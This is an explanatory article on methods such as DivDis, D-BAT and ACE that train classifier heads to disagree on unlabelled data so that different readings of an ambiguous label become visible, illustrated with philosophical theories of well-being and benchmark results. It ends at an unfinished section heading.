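# Training classifiers to disagree in order to expose rival readings of "happy" and "better off"

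## Why one set of labels fits several meanings of "happy" and "better off"

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs of faces into "happy" and "not happy". To build one, engineers usually have people label a collection of inputs, then run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Suppose the inputs are short descriptions of lives and the label is "better off". If every life with that label is pleasant, satisfying to the person living it, successful by that person's own aims, and rich in friendship and knowledge, and every life without it has none of these qualities, then the labels fit at least four ideas of what "better off" means equally well. These ideas lead to different labels only for unusual lives, such as that of a contented man whose friends all secretly despise him.

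Since 2022, researchers have published several methods for exposing such hidden alternatives, including DivDis, D-BAT and ACE. All three train a group of classifiers to match the labels on ordinary examples, while encouraging them to disagree with one another on unlabelled examples of another kind. If this works, each classifier learns a different idea, and a person can look at the disputed examples and say which idea they meant.

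A *reading* is one candidate meaning of a label, defined by its extension, the set of cases to which the label applies. Philosophers who give different reasons for calling exactly the same lives good share one reading here, because no classifier's outputs could distinguish their theories. A *head* is one classifier in a group trained together, usually a separate output layer on a shared network.

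### Concepts that come apart

Much of this framing comes from Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at Aligned AI. He uses "model splintering" for cases where the features or concepts underlying a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the concept to those cases. He explained both in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, using a toy example in which smiling faces always carry the printed word "happy" until new images show one without the other.

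Death is a less artificial case. For most of history a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together, so a stopped heart served well enough as the definition. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, describes a hypothetical police AI that still uses the old definition and so arrests heart transplant surgeons. Doctors changed the definition to brain death, and Franklin, Gorman and colleagues expect it to change again if anyone learns to repair brains.

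The everyday concept of death had a fairly clear successor, but some concepts don't. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview is temperature. One successor to the everyday notion is the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and another is how hot a person feels. The two can differ, and both have a fair claim to the word "temperature". "Better off" looks more like temperature than like death, because philosophers have long argued over which of several successors should keep the name.

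### Four readings of "better off"

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit divided theories of what makes a life go best into hedonistic theories, desire-fulfilment theories and objective list theories. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on well-being uses much the same division. Satisfaction with one's life as a whole is not a separate category in Parfit's scheme, but many surveys measure it and some philosophers defend it, so it is included here as a fourth category.

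On the felt-pleasure reading (P), a person is better off the more pleasure and the less pain their life contains. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held versions of this view. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), a device that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want more than experiences.

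Satisfaction with one's life (S) is a judgment rather than a mood. The person considers their life as a whole and judges that it is going well by their own standards. L. W. Sumner defended a qualified version in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), in which the judgment counts only if the person knows the relevant facts about their life and holds their standards autonomously.

Getting what one wants (D) depends on the world as well as the mind. Someone who wants a faithful spouse and has an unfaithful one lacks what they wanted, even if they never find out. Parfit pointed out that fulfilling a desire may not make a person better off. In his example, a man meets a sick stranger and hopes the stranger will recover, which happens years later, when the man has forgotten the meeting. The man's wish has come true, but his own life seems no better for it. One common fix is to count only desires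 about one's own life.

On the objective-goods reading (O), some things are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Parfit's sample list included knowledge, the development of one's abilities and awareness of true beauty, and others add friendship. Critics find it odd that something could improve the life of a person who doesn't care about it at all.

"Happy" usually has one of the first two meanings, while "better off" can have any of the four. The table below labels six kinds of life under each reading, with 1 for "better off" and 0 for "not better off". The values are stipulated for illustration, not measured.

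| Life | Pleasure (P) | Satisfaction (S) | Desire (D) | Objective goods (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary bad life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1: contented but deceived about love and friendship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: constant induced pleasure in a life the person judges a failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3: gloomy but accomplished and proud of it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
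| Case 4: content with very little | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A philosopher could dispute several of these cells. Each of the four names in the table covers a family of theories, and theories in the same family can label the same life differently. Sumner, for example, would probably change two cells in the satisfaction column. The deceived person lacks the facts, and the person content with very little may have lowered their standards under hardship, so both could score 0 on his version. His column would then be identical to the one for objective goods. The two readings would still differ on lives outside the table, such as that of a well-informed person who freely chooses to spend their days counting blades of grass and is satisfied with that.

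### Source data, target data and the functions that fit

A classifier is a function $f$ from an input $x$, here the description of a life, to a label $y$, which is 0 or 1. The *source data* are labelled examples $\mathcal{D}_S=\{(x_1,y_1),(x_2,y_2),\dots\}$ from a distribution $p_S(x,y)$. In the running example, they contain only ordinary good lives and ordinary bad ones. The *target data* are unlabelled examples $\mathcal{D}_T=\{x^t_1,x^t_2,\dots\}$ from a different distribution $p_T(x)$, which also includes the odd lives. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which introduced DivDis, treats the two distributions as different mixtures of the same components. In the table, these components are the six kinds of life, and the last four have zero weight in the source.

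Since the last four rows never occur in the source, all four columns give the same label on every source example. This is *complete correlation*. With $C_1,\dots,C_F$ for the readings and $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation coefficient, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, write the condition as

$$\rho_{p_S}\big(C_i(x),C_j(x)\big)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \rho_{p_T}\big(C_i(x),C_j(x)\big)<1$$

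for every pair of different readings. The readings match perfectly on the source and imperfectly on the target. A toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) has the same structure: a network learns to tell stars from moons in images where the shape always goes with a particular position, and it turns out to have learned the position. Its makers wanted shape. No network could have inferred that from the training images.

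How many functions fit the source data, then? Lee and colleagues gather them into a *near-optimal set*. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions the network could represent, and let $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ be the expected loss of $f$, a measure of how badly its outputs miss the labels on the source distribution $p$. The near-optimal set at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_{p}(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

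If the loss is the fraction of examples misclassified, two classifiers in this set can disagree on at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of source examples, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. With an error limit of 1%, they can disagree on at most 2%. The definition doesn't limit how much they disagree on the target data. Testing on held-out source data, the usual check on a classifier, doesn't help either, because every classifier in the set passes.

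The full set of functions is far too large to search, so Lee and colleagues compare functions only by their outputs on the target data and treat two functions as the same if they agree on every target example. For a target set with one example of each odd life, this leaves $2^4=16$ possible answer patterns, all compatible with the source labels. Four of these are the columns of the table. Sumner's version doesn't add a fifth, because it gives the same answers as objective goods on all four odd lives. Some of the other twelve may match a theory that somebody holds, and some presumably match nothing a person would recognise.

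The choice of target data determines which distinctions can show up. Armstrong made this point in the AXRP interview with images of two stacked digits, either zero over zero or one over one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could do the task equally well using the upper left curve of either zero, or hundreds of other fragments of a stroke. Unlabelled images of a zero over a one separate the top digit from the bottom one, while images that cut digits down the middle would separate other features. In the table, satisfaction and desire differ only for the deceived life, so a target set with no deceived people can't separate them.

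The *mix rate* measures how often the readings part on the target data. Daniels and colleagues define it, in slightly different notation, as

$$r=\Pr_{x\sim p_T}\big[C_1(x),\dots,C_F(x)\ \text{are not all equal}\big].$$

In a target set of 100 lives, with 80 ordinary lives and five of each odd kind, the mix rate for the four readings together is 0.20. It is also 0.20 for pleasure and objective goods, because those two disagree on every odd life, but 0.05 for satisfaction and desire. Some papers report a "spurious ratio", which for two binary readings is one minus the mix rate. The similarly named "mix ratio" in Lee and colleagues' paper describes the source data, not the target set. It is 0 when the source correlation is complete and 1 when the source looks just like the target.

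Daniels and colleagues also formalize concept extrapolation as the problem of training a classifier on labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples so that it reproduces the intended reading on the target distribution. When the correlation is complete, these examples don't determine the answer. The researchers therefore aim first for what they call diverse generalization, a set of classifiers with one for each reading, and then use a few labelled target examples to choose among them.

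### Why ordinary training returns one reading

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the function with the lowest average loss on the source data:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single example and $N$ is the number of examples. Under complete correlation, many functions tie for the minimum. Training still ends with one function, so something other than the labels has to break the tie, and in practice this is mostly simplicity. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, the D-BAT paper, expect ERM with gradient descent to return the simplest model that fits. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a network facing several cues that each allow perfect accuracy ends up with the easiest one. Researchers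 call this tendency *simplicity bias*. Many of them also credit it for large networks generalising well at all, so nobody would want to remove it outright.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strong this bias can be. They built artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. One feature needed only a single straight cut to separate the two classes, while the others needed several because the classes lay in alternating bands. They then scrambled features in the test data to see which ones the trained networks depended on. Performance fell to chance when they scrambled the simple feature but did not change when they scrambled all the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them.

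The image version by Shah and colleagues stacks a handwritten digit on a photograph, zero with a car or one with a truck. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit alone. One of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs, so the photographs were learnable. Networks also learned the complex features in the artificial data easily once the simple one was removed. In a harsher test, the simple feature matched the label only 95% of the time while the complex ones always did, and the networks still relied on the simple feature, with its 5% error.

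*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) offers a closer parallel to four readings of one label. Their training images show small figures whose colour, shape, scale and orientation always vary together, so any of the four predicts the class. On test images that break this link, the predictions of all three network types they tried followed colour far more than any other cue, and in two of the three they matched the other cues no more often than chance. When the researchers left colour out, the networks mainly followed scale instead. They suggest that simple cues need shorter descriptions, and that far more settings of a network's numbers implement a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is much more likely to produce a network that uses a simple cue.

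It is natural to hope that more data would help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula that shows when it should. They model training as a search for the shortest total description of the labels, in which the learner pays once to describe the model $p$ and again for each label that the model predicts imperfectly:

$$\hat p_N=\arg\min_{p}\Big[\,L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{*}_x\,\|\,p_x\big)\Big].$$

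$L(p)$ is the length of the model's description in bits. The second term is the number of examples, $N$, times the average extra bits per label from using $p$ instead of the true label probabilities $p^{*}$. When a complex feature predicts better than a simple one, its advantage grows with $N$ and eventually exceeds the extra length of its description. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured handwritten digits shifted from one feature to another much as the formula predicts.

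Under complete correlation, no such advantage accumulates. Two readings that fit the source equally well have the same second term, so the gap between their totals is the gap in $L(p)$, whatever $N$ is. Adding another million ordinary lives would leave the simpler reading exactly as far ahead. The formula describes an idealised learner that real training only approximates, but the reasoning depends little on the formula's details. A different kind of example, such as a labelled life of the deceived or the gloomy sort, would change the result.

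An alternative is to train an ensemble, a group of classifiers that start from different random points. Ensembles often improve accuracy, but they are much less useful for finding different readings because their members share the bias. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiments from ten random starts, and the order of preference among cues hardly changed. Shah and colleagues trained ensembles of independent networks on their artificial data and found that the ensembles still ignored every complex feature. They suspect that ensembles usually improve accuracy by combining several simple features.

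Lee and colleagues trained a plain ensemble of two models on photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, the ensemble scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. On a small artificial problem with three inputs, their independently trained models were alike in a different way, each using a roughly equal blend of all three inputs instead of specialising. A blend may be worse than a single simple reading for someone looking for rival readings, because it matches no one's idea of the label.

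Little has changed since then. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) still lists ensembles among the common remedies that have limited success against simplicity bias. Yunis (2026), in the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports a training method that overcomes misleading correlations in simple settings. But in the thesis's language-modelling experiments, several methods of making ensemble members differ gave no better results on unfamiliar text than letting them differ by chance.

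The philosophical theories don't settle which reading of "better off" ERM would return, because simplicity here is relative to the learner. Marty and colleagues note that $L(p)$ depends on whatever prior knowledge the training procedure contains. If the descriptions of lives mention moods in plain words but leave achievements to be pieced together from the story, pleasure is probably the simplest reading. A form that lists each person's goals and ticks off the ones they reached would favour desire. ERM might also return something that isn't in the table. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks were always right where the three cues agreed, but none of the three fully accounted for this, and Scimeca and colleagues concluded that the networks had probably found a further, unlabelled cue. Cheerful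 prose is one obvious candidate for such a cue in written descriptions of lives.

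## Two ways of forcing classifiers to disagree

In February 2022 two groups published similar remedies for the bias that members of an ensemble share. Both keep the usual loss on the source data and add a term, calculated on the target data, that penalises classifiers for giving similar answers there. The added term needs no target labels, because it only compares the classifiers' outputs. DivDis, by Lee and colleagues, pushes the answers of different heads towards statistical independence, while D-BAT, by Pagliardini and colleagues, pushes classifiers towards opposite answers. Each method works best on a different kind of target data.

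### DivDis: heads with independent answers

DivDis trains one network with several heads. The heads share layers, called the backbone, that turn an input into a list of numerical features. Each head adds only a final layer that turns those features into a probability for each label, so adding a head takes very little extra computation. At every training step, the program draws a batch of source examples and a batch of target examples, passes both through the network and adds up three terms.

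The cross-entropy term trains every head to fit the source labels. For each source example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct label. The term is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

The second term is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the target batch. This measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The program estimates how often each combination of answers occurs and compares that with how often it would occur if the two heads answered independently:

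$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(\hat y_i=a,\hat y_j=b)\,\log\frac{p(\hat y_i=a,\hat y_j=b)}{p(\hat y_i=a)\,p(\hat y_j=b)}.$$

Suppose two fully confident heads each give the label 1 to half of 100 target examples, and they agree on 90. Both answer 1 on 45 examples and both answer 0 on another 45, while each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs 5 times. Independent heads would have 25 examples in each of these four cells. With logarithms to base 2, the mutual information is

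$$2\times0.45\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25}+2\times0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25}\approx0.53\ \text{bits}.$$

The mutual information between the two heads' answers is 1 bit if they agree on everything and 0 if they agree on exactly half. It is also 1 bit if they disagree on everything, since anyone who knew one head's answer could reverse it to get the other's.

Lee and colleagues wanted this last property. A head that reverses every answer another head gives on the target data disagrees with it completely but relies on the same features. A pleasure detector with its output reversed would not help someone looking for a second reading of "better off".

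Independence has a loophole, however. A head that gives every target example the same label has zero mutual information with any other head, because a constant answer reveals nothing. The third term, a regularizer, closes the loophole by comparing the share of each label in a head's target answers with an expected share $p(y)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

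$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. If the expected split is even, the penalty is 1 bit for a head that labels everything 1, but only 0.03 bits for a head with a 60–40 split. The user must choose $p(y)$, and Lee and colleagues suggest using the label shares in the source data if the target shares are likely to be similar. A poor guess did limited harm in their test on bird photographs, where even an expected share of 0.1 gave results close to 80%.

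The complete objective is

$$\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the added terms. A training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, mostly because the network has to process two batches. On a small two-dimensional problem, Lee and colleagues could watch the heads separate. For roughly the first hundred steps both heads learned much the same function as ordinary training does, and their mutual information rose. Then it fell, and the heads moved to different features while still fitting the source labels.

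These terms do not refer to the readings that people hold, as a calculation with the four readings of "better off" shows. Suppose that half of the 80 ordinary lives in the earlier target set of 100 are good. Heads that reproduced pleasure and objective goods would have a mutual information of 0.30 bits. Satisfaction and desire, which differ only on the deceived lives, would have 0.76, so the loss strongly favours the first pair. But a desire head paired with one that reverses its answers on all the odd lives would have 0.28, slightly lower than either pair. The second head would classify the deceived and the artificially pleased as better off, but not the gloomy achiever or the person content with little, which matches no column of the table. If DivDis finds a recognisable reading, then, that must be partly because of the features that the network finds easy to learn.

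### D-BAT: each new model opposes the last

Pagliardini and colleagues began with a worst case. Suppose some function labels both the source and the target correctly. Nobody knows which function that is, but it must be among those that fit the source. An ordinary classifier's error on the target data therefore can't exceed its largest disagreement with any function that fits the source:

$$\mathcal{L}_T(f_1,f^{*})\ \le\ \max_{f_2\ \text{fits the source}}\ \mathcal{L}_T(f_1,f_2).$$

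Here $f_1$ is the ordinary classifier, $f^{*}$ is the correct function, and $\mathcal{L}_T$ measures how far two functions differ on the target data. D-BAT tries to find the function that reaches this maximum, which is the alternative that would give $f_1$ the largest error on the target data if it were correct.

The procedure has two steps. First, the researchers train $f_1$ by ERM and leave it unchanged. They then train a separate network, $f_2$, to minimise its source loss plus $\alpha$ times an agreement penalty on the target data. For one target example $x$ with two possible labels, the penalty is

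$$A_x(f_1,f_2)=-\ln\big[p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big],$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that $f_1$ gives to the label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models give different labels, if each draws its label at random from its own probabilities. When both models give 0.9 to the same class, it is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$, and the penalty is 1.71. When they give 0.9 to opposite classes, it is $0.81+0.01=0.82$, and the penalty is only 0.20. A second model that stays at 0.5 pays 0.69 whatever the first one predicts. If both are certain of the same label, the penalty is infinite.

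The table compares the two measures at different rates of agreement. The mutual information values are for fully confident heads with balanced answers, and the D-BAT values are the average penalties when each model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its preferred label.

| Share of target examples on which the two agree | Mutual information (DivDis) | Average penalty (D-BAT) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1.71 |
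| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.56 |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.96 |
| 0% | 1 bit | 0.20 |

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once but found it unstable. Their sequential procedure extends to more models and penalizes each new one for agreeing with the earlier ones. With only two labels, though, a third model can't disagree with both earlier models on an example where they already disagree with each other.

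Pagliardini and colleagues proved that, in a simple case, training a second model to disagree with the first makes it learn a different feature rather than the same feature in reverse. Suppose colour and shape both match the label on every source example, the first model has learned colour, and the target data contain colours and shapes in new combinations. A second model that minimises the D-BAT objective then follows shape and ignores colour. It can't reverse colour everywhere because it must also fit the source labels, and on the target examples where colour and shape conflict, reversing colour is the same as following shape.

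With four readings, the outcome depends on which one the first model has learned. If it has learned pleasure, the opposite answers on the four odd lives are those of objective goods, so D-BAT would miss satisfaction and desire. If it has learned desire, no column in the table has the opposite answers.

A network can also disagree with the first model without learning a new feature. If it finds it easier to tell source examples from target examples, it can follow the labels on anything that looks like source data and reverse the first model's answers on the rest. Pagliardini and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. They found that large networks were especially prone to it and needed a smaller $\alpha$, a weight that ranged from 1 down to one millionth across their experiments. A similar problem could easily arise with written descriptions of lives, for instance if one person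 wrote the ordinary ones and another wrote the odd ones.

### What the methods achieved on benchmarks

The main test of DivDis is the one that the ordinary ensemble failed, in which every source photograph shows a bird on its matching background. The photographs come from Waterbirds, a collection made by pasting pictures of birds onto scenes of land or water. The unlabelled target data were the original validation photographs, which also include birds on mismatched backgrounds. The researchers trained two heads and used 16 labelled target photographs to choose the better one. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst.

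DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for the ensemble and 7.0% for ERM. Choosing among the ensemble's members in the same way, with labelled target photographs, raised its score only to 36.0%, so a poor choice of member doesn't explain the low score. Without the regularizer, DivDis scored 77.5%, so most of the gain came from the mutual-information term.

Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise with photographs of celebrities and with MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives worst-group accuracies. Its "best alternative" column shows the higher of the scores for Group DRO and JTT, two methods that give extra weight to groups or examples that a classifier gets wrong.

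| Label | Cue that always went with it in the source | ERM | Best alternative | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

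The comparison is somewhat uneven, because ERM, Group DRO and JTT had no access to the unlabelled target data. The reweighting methods also depend on examples that break the correlation, and the source data contained none. Even ERM beat DivDis in one row. Hair is presumably easier to see than cheekbones, so the bias towards simple features may already have favoured the intended label there. The last row is the most relevant to written descriptions of lives, because it is the only one that uses text. DivDis did well on it, although a negation word is a much cruder cue than a person's satisfaction with their life.

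The MNIST-CIFAR task uses Shah and colleagues' images, each of which joins a digit to a car or truck. In the source data, each digit always appears with the same type of vehicle, while the target data includes all combinations. The intended label depends on the vehicle. DivDis scored over 75%, while ERM, Group DRO and JTT did no better than chance (50%).

Pagliardini and colleagues built a similar task and reported the better of two D-BAT models, which scored 73.3% against 50.0% for ERM. D-BAT's score fell to 58.0% when the target images contained frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. The choice of target images mattered much less when clothing replaced the vehicles. D-BAT scored 94.8% with target images of the same coats and dresses as in the test and 89.0% with other kinds of clothing. On coloured digits, it scored 90.2% against ERM's 12.3%. Target examples can therefore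 help even if they differ from the cases of interest, but the benefit varies a great deal.

Gains were often smaller on data with less severe correlations. In standard Waterbirds, where the background predicts the bird 95% of the time, D-BAT improved accuracy from 86.0% to 88.7%. It made almost no difference on photographs of household objects. Both methods did well on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that tests whether a classifier can detect tumours at a hospital not included in the source data. With unlabelled images from a further hospital as target data, D-BAT reached 88.8%, compared with 80.3% for ERM. DivDis scored 90.4% in a separate experiment on the same dataset.

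All these figures describe the better classifier of a pair. They show that one head learned something close to the intended label, but not that the other learned a coherent alternative. This doesn't matter if the goal is ordinary accuracy, but comparing rival readings requires both heads to be intelligible.

The results also depend on whether the network was pretrained. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of both methods on Waterbirds with and without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the worst group, DivDis scored 81.3% with pretraining and 28.9% without it, and D-BAT scored 59.1% and 25.3%. Both scores without pretraining are well below chance. In these tests, forced disagreement helped the network classify images by the bird only when it already had features suited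 to recognising birds.

### Each loss has a preferred mix rate

In an appendix, Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. They cite a toy problem from Lee and colleagues' paper, in which each input is a point in a square with horizontal coordinate $x_1$ and vertical coordinate $x_2$. The source points lie in the upper left quarter, with label 0, and the lower right quarter, with label 1. Either a vertical or a horizontal boundary through the middle separates them perfectly. Classifiers that use these two boundaries disagree everywhere in the other two quarters. Suppose the first classifier uses the horizontal boundary and the intended one is vertical. The test is which loss leads the second classifier to the vertical boundary.

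Pagliardini and colleagues found that maximizing disagreement gives the vertical boundary, while minimizing mutual information gives a diagonal one. But they drew their target points only from the two disputed quarters. Lee and colleagues had drawn theirs from all four quarters, and with those points DivDis found both the horizontal and the vertical boundary. The mix rate, the share of target examples on which the readings disagree, was 1 in D-BAT's test and 0.5 in DivDis's.

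Benoit and colleagues proved that this difference is enough to reverse the result. Their Proposition 1 compares D-BAT with a sequential version of DivDis, in which the first classifier stays fixed at the horizontal boundary. It assumes that classifiers draw a straight boundary through the centre of the square and assign each label with complete certainty.

| Mix rate | Second classifier under D-BAT | Second classifier under sequential DivDis |
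|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertical boundary, as intended | Diagonal boundary |
| 0.5 | Horizontal boundary with the labels reversed | Vertical boundary, as intended |

At a mix rate of 1, the intended classifier disagrees with the first one on every target point, which is what D-BAT's penalty favours. Sequential DivDis instead trains for independence, which requires the second classifier to agree with the first on half the points, so it cuts each disputed quarter of the square in two. The resulting diagonal boundary fits the source data but blends the two coordinates. It would match the intended labels on 75% of data spread evenly over the square.

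At a mix rate of 0.5, the intended classifier agrees with the first one on half the target points, and this time training for independence leads to it. D-BAT now fails badly because half the target points look just like source points, and the penalty is infinite if the two classifiers agree on any of them with certainty. The only way to avoid the penalty is to reverse the horizontal classifier everywhere, which mislabels every source point.

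For sequential DivDis, the boundary turns gradually between these extremes. If $r$ is the mix rate, its angle from the horizontal is

$$\beta=90^\circ-\arctan\frac{2r-1}{r},\qquad 0.5\le r\le1.$$

The angle is 45° at $r=1$, about 56° at $r=0.75$ and 90° at $r=0.5$, and only 90° gives the intended boundary. The proof doesn't cover the original DivDis, which trains its heads together, but in experiments it also recovered the intended boundary at $r=0.5$ but not at $r=1$. Networks that could learn curved boundaries showed the same pattern.

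Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix rate in the MNIST-CIFAR task by changing how often digits and vehicles appeared in mismatched pairs. D-BAT again did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Away from these rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. The pattern remained even when they chose the best weight for the disagreement term at every mix rate or trained more classifiers. As the mix rate approached 0, both methods inevitably fell towards chance.

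The effect was much smaller on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the intended label and gender was a correlated cue. The table gives average accuracy.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method still scores best where the theory predicts, but its score drops by less than two points at the other method's preferred mix rate. D-BAT doesn't beat sequential DivDis even at a mix rate of 1. So the direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size depends heavily on the task. The effect may partly explain DivDis's lead over D-BAT on Waterbirds, where the validation photographs show each kind of bird on land and water equally often, which gives a mix rate of 0.5.

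In a further experiment, Benoit and colleagues showed that the relevant mix rate also depends on the network. They divided ten classes of photographs into two groups to make an intended label, then found two other ways of labelling the photographs. One was especially easy for a plain fully connected network and the other for a ResNet, a standard image network. All three labellings agreed on the source data. In the target data, the intended label was the exact opposite of one easy labelling and unrelated to the other.

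When the intended label opposed the labelling that the plain network tends to learn, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the plain network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When it opposed the labelling that the ResNet tends to learn, D-BAT scored 55.4% with the plain network and 77.0% with the ResNet. The scores differ because D-BAT's first step is ordinary training, which produces whichever labelling the network learns most readily. The second model reaches the intended label only if disagreeing with that particular labelling leads there. A user therefore needs some idea of what the first model has learned to choose a suitable target set for D-BAT.

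Readings of "better off" would make this even harder. In the set of 100 lives, pleasure and objective goods have a mix rate of 0.20, well below the preferred point of either method. Removing ordinary lives would raise it, but no choice of proportions would give every pair of readings in the table a mix rate of 0.5. Satisfaction and desire differ only on the deceived life, and desire and objective goods differ only on the life content with very little, so each of those lives would have to make up half the target set. Satisfaction and objective goods would then disagree on the whole set.

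Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate and combining the two losses accordingly, or collecting target data with a suitable mix rate. ACE, the later method by Daniels and colleagues, instead requires disagreement on only part of the target data.

### Input gradients and later work

An older method needs no target data at all. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compared classifiers by their input gradients, which measure how much each classifier's output would change if a given part of its input changed slightly. They penalised pairs of classifiers whose gradients pointed the same way at the source examples:

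$$\delta(f_i,f_j)=\nabla_h f_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h f_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the input, or the list of features that a shared backbone extracts from it. The penalty pushes classifiers that depend on the same corner of an image to use different parts of it. In a test where each image contained four small pictures that all predicted the label, 32 ordinary models all relied on the handwritten digit. A group of 32 trained with the gradient penalty included models that used each of the four pictures, although accuracy on the hardest was only 61.1%. But two networks can have perpendicular gradients and still use the same information, as Pagliardini and colleagues point out. When Lee and colleagues tried the method with two classifiers on their version of Waterbirds, it scored 33.4%, no better than an ordinary ensemble. It also failed in their tests with larger images. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022),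 in *Predicting is not Understanding*, replaced the penalty with a constraint that makes the models independent, then combined the features those models found into a single model.

Some later researchers have instead used forced disagreement to detect inputs that a classifier shouldn't be trusted with. Pagliardini and colleagues had already shown that D-BAT ensembles were less confident than ordinary ones on unfamiliar images. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) describes training with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one that may contain objects of unknown classes. The model's heads develop different biases on the unlabelled data, and when they disagree strongly about an example, it probably belongs to an unknown class. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a method for aerial and satellite images that blurs each training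 image with a 30% probability. The heads learn to label the clear images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones.

The reason the heads disagree hardly matters for detecting outsiders. A blurred photograph of a harbour is suspicious if the heads give it different labels, even if none of them has learned a concept that a person could name. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of training could separate readings of "better off".

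The original problem of misleading correlations is still difficult for many other methods that use unlabelled target data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares a range of them on three benchmarks where such correlations occur and target data are scarce. Most generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. Many of these methods train the network to represent source and target inputs similarly, which can lead it to match backgrounds or colours instead of objects. The results suggest that unlabelled examples are of little use without a good way of deciding what the network should learn from them, though they don't show how DivDis or D-BAT would do on the same benchmarks.

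## Disagreeing only where the readings part: the ACE method

DivDis works best when the readings disagree on about half the target data, and D-BAT when they disagree on all of it. Neither suits a collection of mostly ordinary lives, on which the readings usually agree. ACE, which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, trains two heads to disagree on only a limited share of the target examples, those where their answers already differ most, and leaves them free to agree on the rest. The user sets this share, which should be a lower bound on the true mix rate. It is 10% in ACE 0.1 and 50% in ACE 0.5.

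### One training step on 1,000 vignettes

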